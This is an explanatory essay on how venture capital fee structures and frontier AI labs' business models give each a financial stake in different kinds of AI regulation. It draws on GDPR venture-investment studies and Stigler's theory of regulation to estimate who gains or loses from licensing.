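# Venture investors, leading AI labs and what each stands to gain or lose from AI regulation

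## Venture funds, frontier labs and the rules in dispute

Regulating artificial intelligence changes what AI companies are worth, and so what their owners stand to earn. Venture capital firms and the leading AI labs both have a large financial stake in new rules, and both are prominent in the US debate over them. Venture capital firms invest in young technology companies, many of which now build AI products. The leading labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Critics of the investors say the firms oppose regulation because it would hurt their startups, while critics of the labs say the labs invite regulation because it would hurt their competitors.

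Both explanations depend on details that rarely come up in the debate, such as how venture partners are paid and which of several quite different rules a government is considering.

### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a pool of money that a venture firm raises from outside investors, puts into young companies in exchange for shares, and pays back with any gains after about ten years. Most US funds are partnerships. The venture firm is the general partner, and its people choose the companies, often sit on their boards, and decide when to sell the shares. The outside investors are limited partners, who supply most of the money and leave the decisions to the firm. They include pension funds, university endowments, insurance companies and some wealthy individuals, according to *Adventure Capital*, a law review article on the industry's history.

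The money has to go back to the limited partners, so every investment needs an exit. Either another company buys the startup, or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange. Funds usually last ten to twelve years, but Chambers' legal guide *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) notes that some well-established firms run "evergreen" funds, which have no fixed end. Venture-backed companies make up less than a quarter of one percent of new US businesses, yet *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) puts their share of stock market debuts between 1995 and 2018 at 47%.

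The partners in the venture firm earn money in two ways. Each year they collect a management fee, typically 2% of the capital that investors have committed. They also take carried interest, a share of the fund's profit, typically 20%. Suppose the limited partners commit $500 million. The fee comes to $10 million a year, however the companies fare. If the fund's holdings eventually bring in $1.5 billion, the profit is $1 billion and the carried interest $200 million. If they bring in only $200 million, the limited partners lose $300 million, and the venture partners get no carried interest but owe nothing either. Leaving out fees and the finer contract terms, a fund of size K that brings in V yields carried interest of

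0.2 × max(0, V − K).

A venture fund's partners share in its gains but not its losses, so their payoff is like that of a stock option. As Broughman and Wansley observe, it grows more valuable as the companies take more risk. Power-law returns, in which one or two companies usually produce most of a fund's gains, also push the partners to favor risk.

Limited partners have little reason to restrain venture funds, since venture capital is a small part of a large institution's holdings. A founder, by contrast, has most of her wealth in one company. Founders and investors therefore have different attitudes to risk, even when they sign the same letter to a legislator.

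### What a leading lab sells

A leading lab, or frontier lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models and sells mostly access to them. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), writes that the company earns revenue from subscriptions for consumers and workplaces, advertising and commerce around the free version of ChatGPT, and an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model for a fee based on use. Friar reports that annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while computing capacity grew at nearly the same rate.

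Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021, reported annualized revenue of $47 billion in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were both still losing money then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. The company had taken in $33.2 billion over nine months and had committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, according to the prospectus figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). A company with commitments on that scale needs high revenue for years, so it could lose a great deal from any rule that delays a release and gain a great deal from any rule that reduces competition.

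Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it tells buyers of its stock that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. These arrangements give directors room to turn down profit, but shareholders still have a stake in the outcome, and an outsider cannot tell from the charter how often directors will turn profit down.

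All of this business depends on the model staying on computers that the lab controls. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. If the lab keeps the file, customers can only send requests and receive answers, and the lab can charge for each request, refuse some, watch for abuse, and cut a customer off. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer gives up the fees for each request and the ability to withdraw the model, because other people have copies on their own machines.

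People in the policy debate often loosely call models with published weights "open source". Programmers generally reserve that term for software that comes without restrictions on use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) applies it to any model that is freely available online, even under a license that restricts its use. "Open-weight" is more precise, since a developer may publish the weights but keep the training data secret.

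A startup can rent a lab's model through an API, which leaves it dependent on a supplier that may also compete with it, or it can download an open-weight model and pay only for the computers to run it. Investors in startups that use open-weight models have a stake in rules about releasing weights, even if none of those startups ever trains a large model.

### Seven kinds of rule

"AI regulation" covers at least seven things, and they differ in who has to do something and at what moment.

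| Kind of rule | What it involves | Who must act | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Government approval for certain models | The developer applies and an agency decides | Before training, before release, or both |
| Registration | Notice to an agency that a model or a large training run exists | The developer | Usually before or during training |
| Published safety plan | A public account of how the developer tests for dangers and what it will do if it finds them | The developer | Usually before release, with later updates |
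| Audit | An outsider's check on a model, or on whether the developer keeps to its plan | The developer gives access and the auditor reports | Before release or at set intervals |
| Liability | Payment for harm | An injured person or a public lawyer sues and a court decides | After the harm |
| Rules on use | Limits on AI in a given setting, such as hiring or lending | The business that uses the model, sometimes its supplier too | When the business puts the model to work |
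| Federal preemption | A national law or policy that overrides state laws on the same matter | The federal government acts and the states give way | When the national measure takes effect |

Licensing and registration are the two rules people most often confuse, perhaps because both begin with a form. A developer that has registered a model can keep working even if the agency hasn't acted on the form, but one that needs a license must wait for approval. Licensing therefore makes delay itself harmful to developers, and it lets the agency decide who may enter the market based on its view of what counts as safe.

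Anderljung and colleagues distinguish binding safety standards from licensing. Their white paper covers "frontier AI models", which they define as highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety on a large scale. They propose registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing. Licensing is one of several ways they consider to make developers meet safety standards. Another is a supervisory authority that finds and punishes violations without approving anything beforehand. The license they consider would cover a model's release and only "potentially" its development. They warn against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. One can therefore support strict, binding safety standards and still oppose licensing, a position that much of the public debate ignores.

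A published safety plan does little to constrain a developer that may write whatever it likes. A legal minimum for the contents, a penalty for breaking the promises, or an audit would give the plan force. Audits vary with who chooses the auditor, who pays, and how much the auditor may see. Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts to examine the models themselves, not just the paperwork, and want the results of risk assessments to decide whether and how a developer releases a model.

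Liability rules do not require developers to get prior approval. When they work, it is because developers fear having to pay damages later. Much depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, the injured party must show that the developer was careless, while under strict liability it is enough to prove the harm and its cause. Open-weight models raise the further problem of whether the original developer should pay for harm that a stranger caused with a modified copy.

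Rules on how AI is used affect a different set of companies. If a state restricts automated hiring decisions, the duty to comply may fall on the employer or the startup that sells the hiring software, rather than on the lab that built the underlying model. A startup could reasonably fear such a rule more than a licensing requirement for the largest models, because it would never need that license.

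Federal preemption limits what states may do and, unlike the other rules in dispute, does not by itself put any duty on AI companies. Congress can replace state laws with a national standard, or it can forbid them without setting one. Two companies that both say they favor preemption may therefore want very different amounts of regulation.

Legislators often combine several of these kinds of rule in one bill, as they did in California's SB 1047. They also have to decide which models a rule covers, and that choice can matter as much as the kind of rule. A common method is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Anderljung and colleagues suggest it as a first way to identify the relevant models but not as a lasting one, because better data and methods can produce a top model with less computation. They also concede that their own definition of a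 frontier model is too imprecise to write into regulation. With a high threshold, a licensing requirement might apply to a handful of companies and no startups. If the threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, the rule will cover more companies every year.

### Interest, conduct and belief

To say that a group "is in it for the money" can mean three separate things, and each needs its own evidence.

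A person has an interest in a policy if it would make her richer or poorer, whether or not she has noticed. Comparing her financial position with and without the policy shows whether she has one. Her conduct is what she does about the policy, such as lobbying, giving to campaigns, testifying or staying quiet, and the evidence for it is in letters, disclosures and payments. Her belief is what she thinks is true about the policy. Belief is the hardest of the three to establish, because a sincere advocate and a cynical one may sign the same letter.

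In the 1970s, US rules discouraged pension funds from investing in risky young companies. Venture firms stood to gain from a change, since more capital under management means more fees, and their trade association, the National Venture Capital Association, lobbied hard for one. In 1979 the Labor Department allowed pension managers to consider the spread of a whole portfolio when judging whether an investment was prudent. New commitments to venture funds, which had run at $100 million to $200 million a year, passed $4 billion a year during the 1980s, according to *Adventure Capital*. This history doesn't show whether the lobbyists believed their argument about prudence or whether it was right. A defender of the change could say that a small, risky holding in a broad portfolio really is prudent.

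*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and lists licensing as an option. If licensing would benefit those companies, their employees helped make the case for a policy in their employers' interest. But the paper carries a notice that authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's organization or agreement with every claim. It is therefore fair evidence of what some lab employees thought worth considering in 2023, but poor evidence of what the labs wanted from governments.

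People's beliefs about AI can also come before their financial interest in it. Someone who expects AI to do enormous good is more likely to invest in it, and someone who thinks it is dangerous may join a lab hoping to steer its development. Their opinions then match their financial interests but were not caused by them.

Considering only their interests, the familiar contrast between investors and labs rests on two claims. The first is that venture investors who back startups and open-weight models lose from rules that favor incumbents. That is close to a truism, and the harder task is to find out which of the seven kinds of rule favor incumbents, and by how much. The second, bolder claim is that the leading labs gain from regulation, above all from licensing, because it would burden their competitors more than themselves. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs.

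## How regulation changes the value of a venture portfolio

How much a venture fund loses from an AI rule depends mostly on how the rule affects its one or two best companies, because the others add little to its gains. Broughman and Wansley illustrate this with figures that Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published from one large institutional investor's records. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. The best investment returned about twenty times its cost in a successful fund, and about seventy times in the most successful funds. Those top funds also had more losing investments than other funds.

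Arithmetic explains the last finding, which looks odd at first. A partner who puts equal stakes into twenty startups, loses nineteen of them entirely and gets back sixty times the stake on the last has tripled the fund. Because losses are limited to the stake and gains are unlimited, investors do better to look for companies that might become enormous and accept that many will fail. Scott Kupor, a colleague of Dixon's, writes that "you can't de-risk your way to a winning venture fund".

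### Why investors want riskier strategies than founders do

Broughman and Wansley propose a "risk-seeking model" of venture capital, in which investors want to gamble and have to persuade founders to do so. For about thirty years, most scholars of venture capital had held that investors sit on boards partly to stop founders from wasting money or taking reckless chances. Broughman and Wansley think this account gets the two sides' attitudes to risk backwards.

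Their example is a startup that needs $20 million. With a cautious strategy, it ends up worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, each equally likely, for an average of $33 million. With a risky strategy, it ends up worth nothing in two of four equally likely cases, $50 million in the third and $150 million in the fourth, for an average of $50 million. An investor with dozens of such companies can rely on the averages and will prefer the risky strategy.

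The founder has only this one company. Broughman and Wansley model her caution by assuming that her satisfaction rises with the square root of her wealth, so she needs four times the money to be twice as satisfied. If she owns half the shares, the cautious strategy is worth as much to her as a guaranteed $14.6 million, and the risky one as much as a guaranteed $11.7 million. She will therefore choose the cautious strategy, although the risky one would pay her more on average.

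Investors can change her choice by buying preferred stock, which usually entitles them to take back what they put in before the founder gets anything. If they first recover their $20 million and then split the rest equally with her, both strategies leave her nothing in two cases out of four. In the other two, the cautious strategy brings her $2.5 million and $27.5 million, while the risky one brings her $15 million and $65 million, so she now prefers the risky strategy too.

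The founder also carries far more risk than before. A higher price for her shares would only partly make up for that risk, since she would own a larger piece of the same uncertain company. Investors may therefore let her sell some of her shares for cash long before the company goes public, as two founders of Groupon did for $300 million and $133 million. They may also let her keep her job when the company struggles, or find her a new one if it fails. Such promises are hard to write into a contract, so they depend on the investors' reputation. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, has announced that it does not replace founders.

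Broughman and Wansley cannot observe what investors tell founders in private, so they infer it from investors' public advice and from patterns across many startups. They accept that some of investors' indulgence of founders may come from venture firms competing for deals. Their model therefore explains investors' incentives better than it shows how often investors get what they want.

The bargain compensates the founder for her risk, and the investors spread theirs over many companies. Everyone else who might be hurt gets nothing for bearing what Broughman and Wansley call "uncompensated risk". The venture investors in FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that stole billions of dollars from its customers, did not even take seats on its board. When a rule makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, some of the value its investors lose existed only because other people were bearing that harm without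 compensation.

Some startups bet on changing the law, a strategy legal scholars call regulatory entrepreneurship. They sell a product that is illegal or arguably so, win users quickly, often at prices below cost, and then ask those users to press officials for a change. Uber did this with taxi rules and Airbnb with limits on short-term rentals, and they ended their first days of public trading worth about $76 billion and $101 billion. Aereo, which sold antennas for watching broadcast television online, lost at the Supreme Court in June 2014 and was bankrupt by November. A venture fund can make up for several failures like Aereo with one success like Uber, but the founder of a failed startup has no such portfolio to offset the loss.

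Broughman and Wansley mention a respectable defense of regulatory entrepreneurs, which is that they can build political support for repealing rules that incumbents have captured. Their history also suggests that strict rules don't always hurt venture funds, since taxi rules kept more cautious competitors away from Uber while it grew. An AI startup would probably find a licensing regime harder to defy, because it would need a data center operator willing to share the legal risk of training a large model without a license.

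### What one rule could cost a fund

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. A winner returns 100 times the fund's investment and the rest return nothing. Each company has a 2% chance of winning, so the fund can expect two winners, which together return $200 million. If a new rule cuts each company's chance to 1.5%, the expected return falls by a quarter, to $150 million.

The partners' carried interest falls by half, because the profit from which they take their 20% shrinks from $100 million to $50 million. This calculation ignores fees and treats the expected result as certain. In reality the number of winners varies, and a fund with one winner or none pays no carried interest. The bottom two rows of the table account for this variation, assuming that the companies succeed or fail independently.

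| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's chance of winning | 2% | 1.5% |
| Expected return | $200 million | $150 million |
| Expected profit | $100 million | $50 million |
| 20% carried interest on the expected profit | $20 million | $10 million |
| Average carried interest when luck varies | $22.7 million | $14.4 million |
| Chance of no carried interest | 40% | 56% |

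When the calculation includes luck, the partners lose about 36% of their carried interest on average instead of half, because their option-like payoff limits their loss. That is still a larger percentage loss than the fund's.

The half-point drop is an assumption, and an actual rule might do much less or much more. If the rule had instead cost every company $100,000 in legal fees, the portfolio would have lost $10 million, a fifth of the loss in the table. A rule that left the odds of success unchanged but cut a winner's payoff from 100 times its stake to 75 times would have cost the full $50 million. Partners who think this way will worry less about paperwork at the typical startup than about anything that might stop one company from becoming huge. The calculation leaves out whatever the partners themselves would lose in a catastrophe that the rule might have prevented.

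### How the loss reaches a startup

A startup that trains large models and a startup that builds products on somebody else's model would feel the same law quite differently.

Under a licensing regime, a company that trains models above the compute threshold has to pay for tests, lawyers and documentation, then wait for a license. The delay may well do more harm than the expense. Investors usually give a startup enough cash for twelve to twenty-four months and decide whether to provide more based on its progress. If a company with eighteen months of cash waits six months for a license, it uses up a third of its money with no product on sale and has less progress to show investors when it needs more.

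A company that builds on another firm's model needs no such license, though rules on use and liability can apply to it directly. Regulation can also affect it through its supplier. If the law makes it expensive or legally risky to publish weights, developers will publish fewer models, and more startups will have to rent from the leading labs. A startup that charges each customer $10 a month and sees its model costs per customer rise from $2 to $4 loses a quarter of its margin, even if no rule applies to it directly. Such losses would build up slowly, because startups could keep using existing open-weight models and would feel the shortage only as those models fell behind the ones for rent.

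Both kinds of company also depend on the next buyer of their shares. A later investor who cannot tell whether a product complies will spend more on checking it, offer a lower price or decline to buy. An acquirer that would inherit the startup's liability will do the same. A rule can therefore reduce the value of a company that complies with it, if outsiders find compliance hard to verify. It can also reduce a startup's value indirectly, by discouraging the large technology companies that might have bought the startup.

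### What Europe's privacy law did to venture investment

Several of these effects appeared after the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. The law, which took effect on May 25, 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for handling personal data. It gives people the right to see, correct and erase the data a company holds on them, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

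The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in Europe with deals elsewhere, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the trend elsewhere to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. If European deals fall from 100 a month to 90 while American deals rise from 100 to 120, the estimated effect is a fall of 25%, because Europe has 90 deals instead of the expected 120. The estimated effect can therefore be much larger than the actual drop in European deals, which is 10% in this example.

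Jia, Jin and Wagman's final paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2021. It uses data from two investment databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, for January 2014 to April 2019. According to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), European ventures had 26.1% fewer monthly deals relative to American ones after the law took effect. The shortfall was about 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data, 30.3% for companies up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals. In a separate account of their work, *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021), they report that first funding rounds fell by 17.8%.

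Different estimates had already entered the policy debate by then. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), the first version of the study, estimated that the number of weekly deals had fallen by 17.6% and the average amount per deal by 39.6%. Together, those declines imply that the money invested fell by about half. *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reported a drop of more than 50%, but presented it as a plain fall in investment rather than a shortfall relative to the United States.

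The 2018 version used only Crunchbase data from July 2017 to September 2018, which covered about four months after the law took effect. It had no data from before the EU adopted the law in 2016, so any investors who pulled back early would have distorted the baseline. The final paper added the second database and more than three years of earlier deals, and it counted deals by month instead of by week. Any of these changes could have changed the estimate. The extra months at the end probably don't explain the larger fall in deals, since the authors found that the effect was strongest in the first six months.

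Deal counts are more reliable than dollar amounts in this research because many companies do not disclose how much they raised. About a fifth of the deals in the 2018 sample lacked a dollar figure or a funding type. In the follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), about a third of the 97,717 deals lacked a dollar amount.

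The follow-up, with Mario Leccese as a fourth author, compares how American and European investors responded. The number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%, and the money invested in them by 13.15%, relative to deals in American ventures. For deals led by European investors, the declines were 12.98% and 4.50%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the work, puts the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year. The number of deals with American investors was down by as much as 26% in the first ten months, but by the end of 2019 the gap had narrowed to about 15%. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European firms. They seem to have adapted to the law, partly by relying on local firms to judge compliance.

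Comparing two continents cannot fully separate the effect of the GDPR from whatever else happened in Europe at the time. In a later revision under the same title, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) therefore also compared industries with more and less exposure to data rules. A general European slump would hit both, so an extra decline in the more exposed industries points more clearly to the law. They found an extra decline of 19.2% in funding rounds that had American investors and no European ones, which is the best evidence that the law had an effect.

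It is also a useful check because Jia and Wagman had financial support from the Data Catalyst Institute, which promoted the earlier results in its *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth* as a warning for American privacy legislation.

Yun's *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (2024) reviewed 31 studies and found modest gains in data protection, along with less startup activity, more market concentration and compliance costs that were heaviest for smaller firms. In their 2026 review, *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein warn that several widely discussed papers have serious flaws, but still conclude that the law has hurt innovation on balance.

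In surveys of German companies, total sales from innovation had not fallen as of 2020, but sales of products new to the market had fallen by 0.9% while sales of products new only to the firm had risen by 1.8%. Smaller and younger companies drove the change. The economy as a whole may have lost little or nothing from this shift, but it matters to venture funds because their power-law returns depend on products that are new to the market.

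### Why a privacy law is an imperfect guide to AI licensing

These studies count new deals and don't measure what a venture fund's holdings were worth. An investor who stops making deals in Europe can invest the money in California instead, so American venture firms could largely avoid the GDPR. Avoiding a national licensing regime in the United States would be much harder, because most of their companies are there. In this respect, the European figures may understate what investors would lose from an American rule.

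In other respects, the European data probably overstate the effect AI licensing would have on venture investment. The GDPR reaches almost any business that handles personal data, including very small ones, while a licensing regime with a high compute threshold might cover no startups at all. The GDPR also sets out general principles and leaves companies to work out what they mean in each case, and Jia and colleagues think that uncertainty over what counted as compliance was one reason investors hesitated. A license settles that question once the agency has granted it. But the GDPR let companies start without a license and face a penalty only later, so licensing could be harsher than anything in the European data for a startup that trains large models. Jia and colleagues are wary of generalizing even between privacy laws, since California's version lets companies collect data unless customers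 opt out.

Europe's experience with the GDPR is most likely to carry over to AI for startups that build on other firms' platforms. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Google, Facebook and Apple tightened their rules for outside developers. Google classified itself in a way that left website publishers responsible for obtaining consent, and Apple reportedly removed apps that shared location data. A lab that becomes liable for misuse of its model could likewise change its terms to pass the duty on to its customers.

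*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, a study of more than 110,000 websites, documents that sites outside the GDPR's legal reach also cut their dealings with outside technology providers. Concentration among those providers rose. An exemption for small AI companies might protect them less than its drafters expect if those companies' suppliers and customers behave as though everyone were covered.

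### Rules that raise a portfolio's value

The GDPR made some startups more attractive to investors. In AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, a trade-press report, Wagman describes a 50% rise in monthly investments in European companies working on privacy and data security. Investments in such companies also rose in the United States, but by less. These increases were too small to offset the decline in investment in other startups, but investors who owned the right companies could still have benefited. Martin and von Grafenstein trace a new compliance software industry to the law and note, with some regret, that much of it developed in America. An AI law that required audits would presumably create customers for startups that test models.

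In the fund example, a rule that raised each company's chance of winning from 2% to 2.5% would raise the expected return to $250 million and, by the same simple calculation, carried interest from $20 million to $30 million. Government purchasing could have this effect. If agencies had to buy AI tools that work with several suppliers' models, a startup could compete for contracts that would otherwise go to whichever large company the agency already used. Investors would also know what a compliant product looks like if the purchasing standard were clear. But if certification cost several million dollars, the same standard would shut out most startups.

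Antitrust action can help or hurt a fund depending on what it restricts. An order that stopped a large company from favoring its own AI products would give startups a better chance of reaching customers. Blocking that company's acquisitions would also protect competition, but it would remove one of the most likely buyers for a startup, and a fund with a ten-year life needs to find buyers for its companies within that time.

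Duties that apply only to the largest developers benefit a startup that competes with the leading labs, since they burden its rivals and spare the startup. A startup that rents the labs' models may be worse off, because the labs may charge more to cover their higher costs. A fund may well own both kinds of company, and sometimes shares in a lab as well, so the same rule can raise the value of one holding and lower the value of another.

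## How a licensing regime could profit a leading lab

A leading lab can profit from a license that costs it money if its competitors can't afford the same license. This is the usual explanation for why a lab might welcome regulation, and it rests on two well-known economic ideas. Whether a given lab would profit depends on the size of its costs and gains, and some of the figures are evidence that it would not.

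### What industries want from the state

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler proposed, in *The theory of economic regulation*, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought that industries obtain regulation from political parties in exchange for votes and campaign resources, whereas the usual view was that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly.

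Stigler argued that an industry might ask for rules instead of cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then take a share of it. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, except that existing refiners would have had to split it with every new one. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

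A license to train or release frontier models would be an entry control of this kind. Stigler also expected industries to try to suppress substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. For a lab that sells access to its model, the closest substitute is an open-weight model.

George Stigler was more careful about the limits of his theory of regulation than many people who cite him. He noted that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, so the smallest refiners received oil quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. He also noted that official procedures are slow and give outsiders a say in the result. His own statistics on occupational licensing were weak, with more than half of the coefficients not significant. He found that states less often licensed occupations whose members worked for businesses, which have a reason to fight higher prices.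 Labs sell to many businesses, so they might meet the same resistance.

ProMarket's anniversary assessment of Stigler's article lists overclaiming as its first weakness and gives the famous sentence as the main example. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute reading, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). In his view, rules that improve health or safety can still hurt competition, because large companies handle the costs better. His examples are the proof of safety and effectiveness that US regulators require for new drugs, and the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. Peltzman's version seems the better guide to AI. A license might both prevent a disaster and protect the labs, so evidence that it protects them would not show that it was a bad idea.

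Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although the phrase now stands for his theory. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a worthwhile license that enriches the labs is not capture, and neither is a bad law that no company lobbied for. Rules that are too weak because of industry lobbying do count.

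### How a burden on everyone can help one company

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, consider an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Raising the competitors' costs is profitable immediately, even if nobody goes out of business, because competitors with higher costs sell less and the dominant firm can raise its price or take more of the market. If the dominant firm instead tries to ruin them by selling below cost, it loses money now in the hope of profits later. A mandatory product standard may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Some firms may even seek regulation that raises their own costs.

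The strategy pays if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises that firm's own average cost. How far the price rises depends on how much of the market the rivals hold. Call their share of sales f, the responsiveness of their supply to price s, and the responsiveness of customers' demand to price d. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the model implies that

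price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × f·s / (f·s + d),

where marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose s is 2 and d is 1. If the rivals hold 60% of the market, every dollar added to their marginal cost raises the price by about 55 cents. If they hold 5%, it raises the price by about 9 cents. A company whose small rivals hardly matter therefore gains very little by burdening them.

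Licensing fits this model imperfectly. Most of the expense is a fixed cost, because a developer pays for tests, lawyers and documentation whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* notes that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so a rival that stays in business has little reason to raise its prices. The leading lab benefits only if the cost drives some rivals out or stops others from starting.

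### When the lab comes out ahead

The condition for a lab to profit from a license is therefore

profit from customers who would have gone to excluded rivals > the lab's own compliance costs + its losses from delay.

The left side should include anything extra the lab can charge its existing customers once those rivals are gone.

If a license cost each developer $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the license, while a startup with $40 million in revenue would spend 50%. The startup would probably close or stop training its own models. These percentages don't show how much the lab would earn if such startups left the market.

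Suppose five such startups close. Their customers had been spending $200 million a year, and 30% of that now goes to one lab. The rest goes to other labs or is no longer spent. The lab takes in $60 million more. If half of that is profit, it gains $30 million, which is $10 million more than its compliance costs.

Any wait for the license soon uses up that gain. If a new model would add 10% to the lab's revenue, each day of delay costs about $5.5 million in sales and $2.7 million in profit, unless customers buy later. After four days, the lab would be worse off than if no license were required.

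The startups' present revenue may understate what the lab gains by excluding them, because one of them could become a major competitor. Anthropic was a startup in 2021. If there were a 5% chance that one of the five would have grown enough to take $1 billion a year in profit from the lab, excluding them would be worth an average of $50 million a year, more than everything else in the example. A lab that plans far ahead therefore has the same reason as a venture fund to think mostly about the rare startup that becomes very large. But that benefit is years away and quite uncertain, while the delay costs the lab money this quarter.

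The compliance bill may shrink. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. If the startup's bill fell from $20 million to $2 million, it would pay 5% of its revenue and might well survive. Automation would do less to shorten the wait for an official decision.

### What an exemption does to the result

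If the regime exempts every developer with revenue below $500 million, the five startups pay nothing and keep their customers, while the lab still pays $20 million for its license.

| Yearly effect on the lab | License for everyone, no delay | License for everyone, one-week delay | Small developers exempt, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from excluded startups' customers | $30 million | $30 million | $0 |
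| Compliance cost | −$20 million | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Loss from delay | $0 | −$19 million | $0 |
| Result | +$10 million | −$9 million | −$20 million |

An exemption doesn't protect every potential competitor to a leading lab. A company with revenue just over $500 million would pay about 4% of that revenue to comply, forty times the lab's percentage, and it is a more serious competitor than any of the startups. Some companies might limit their growth to stay below the threshold.

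What the threshold measures also matters. A compute threshold can cover a young company that uses investors' money to train a large model before it has any sales, whereas a revenue threshold would exempt that company until its revenue grew large enough. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects a fixed threshold to reach smaller firms eventually and doubts that all of them could comply. Ball also notes that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run.

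Ball would rather regulate frontier companies than individual models. If only the largest developers counted as frontier companies, startups would stay exempt no matter how cheap training became. A lab that hoped to use regulation against startups should dislike this design, so a lab's reaction to it would be some evidence of its motives.

### Why open-weight developers are a separate case

The burden of a duty not to release a dangerous model's weights depends little on the developer's size. A lab that keeps its weights on its own computers can comply without changing its business, but an open-weight developer cannot comply just by spending more, however rich it is. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing, so, as Ball observes, the developer cannot guarantee that they will last. The developer often cannot monitor how people use the model either.

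A large company that publishes its weights could therefore lose more from such a duty than a tiny startup that keeps its weights closed. A revenue exemption would spare small open-weight developers, and a compute exemption would spare those with small models, but neither would help a rich company that wants to give away a frontier model. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but that later models could change this.

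Businesses that have to rent a model instead of using a downloaded one would probably rent it from a leading lab. The labs may gain more from this than from winning the startups' customers. In the earlier example of a startup whose model costs rise from $2 to $4 per customer, the extra $2 goes to the model's supplier. The labs' gain would depend on how many models count as dangerous. If the duty covered only a few of the most capable, most startups could keep using their current open-weight models.

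### Which rivals the labs have reason to fear

The argument also assumes that startups compete with the leading labs, but few startups train frontier models. An economist at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that using regulation to keep newcomers out makes little sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. A $20 million license adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion run, and a company that can raise $1 billion can presumably raise another $20 million. Compliance costs therefore matter most for companies well behind the frontier, which a carefully drafted licensing rule wouldn't cover.

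Another expert, who worked at a US think tank on technology policy, gave a different reason in early 2024. This expert thought AI companies were not yet trying to build competitive moats through regulation because they had not yet commercialized their products. That reason no longer holds, since the labs now have a good deal of business to protect.

The leading labs' most dangerous competitors are probably one another, and a license would give none of them much advantage over the others, since each would pay roughly the same 0.1%. But a former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to spend money to catch up. This could hurt another leading lab as well as a startup, if that lab had neglected safety or spent too little on it.

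Salop and Scheffman describe how costs that fall equally on every firm can raise a whole industry's profits if newcomers cannot enter, customers have few alternatives, and marginal costs rise by more than average costs. A license fee raises average costs by more than marginal costs, so I would not expect the labs as a group to profit this way.

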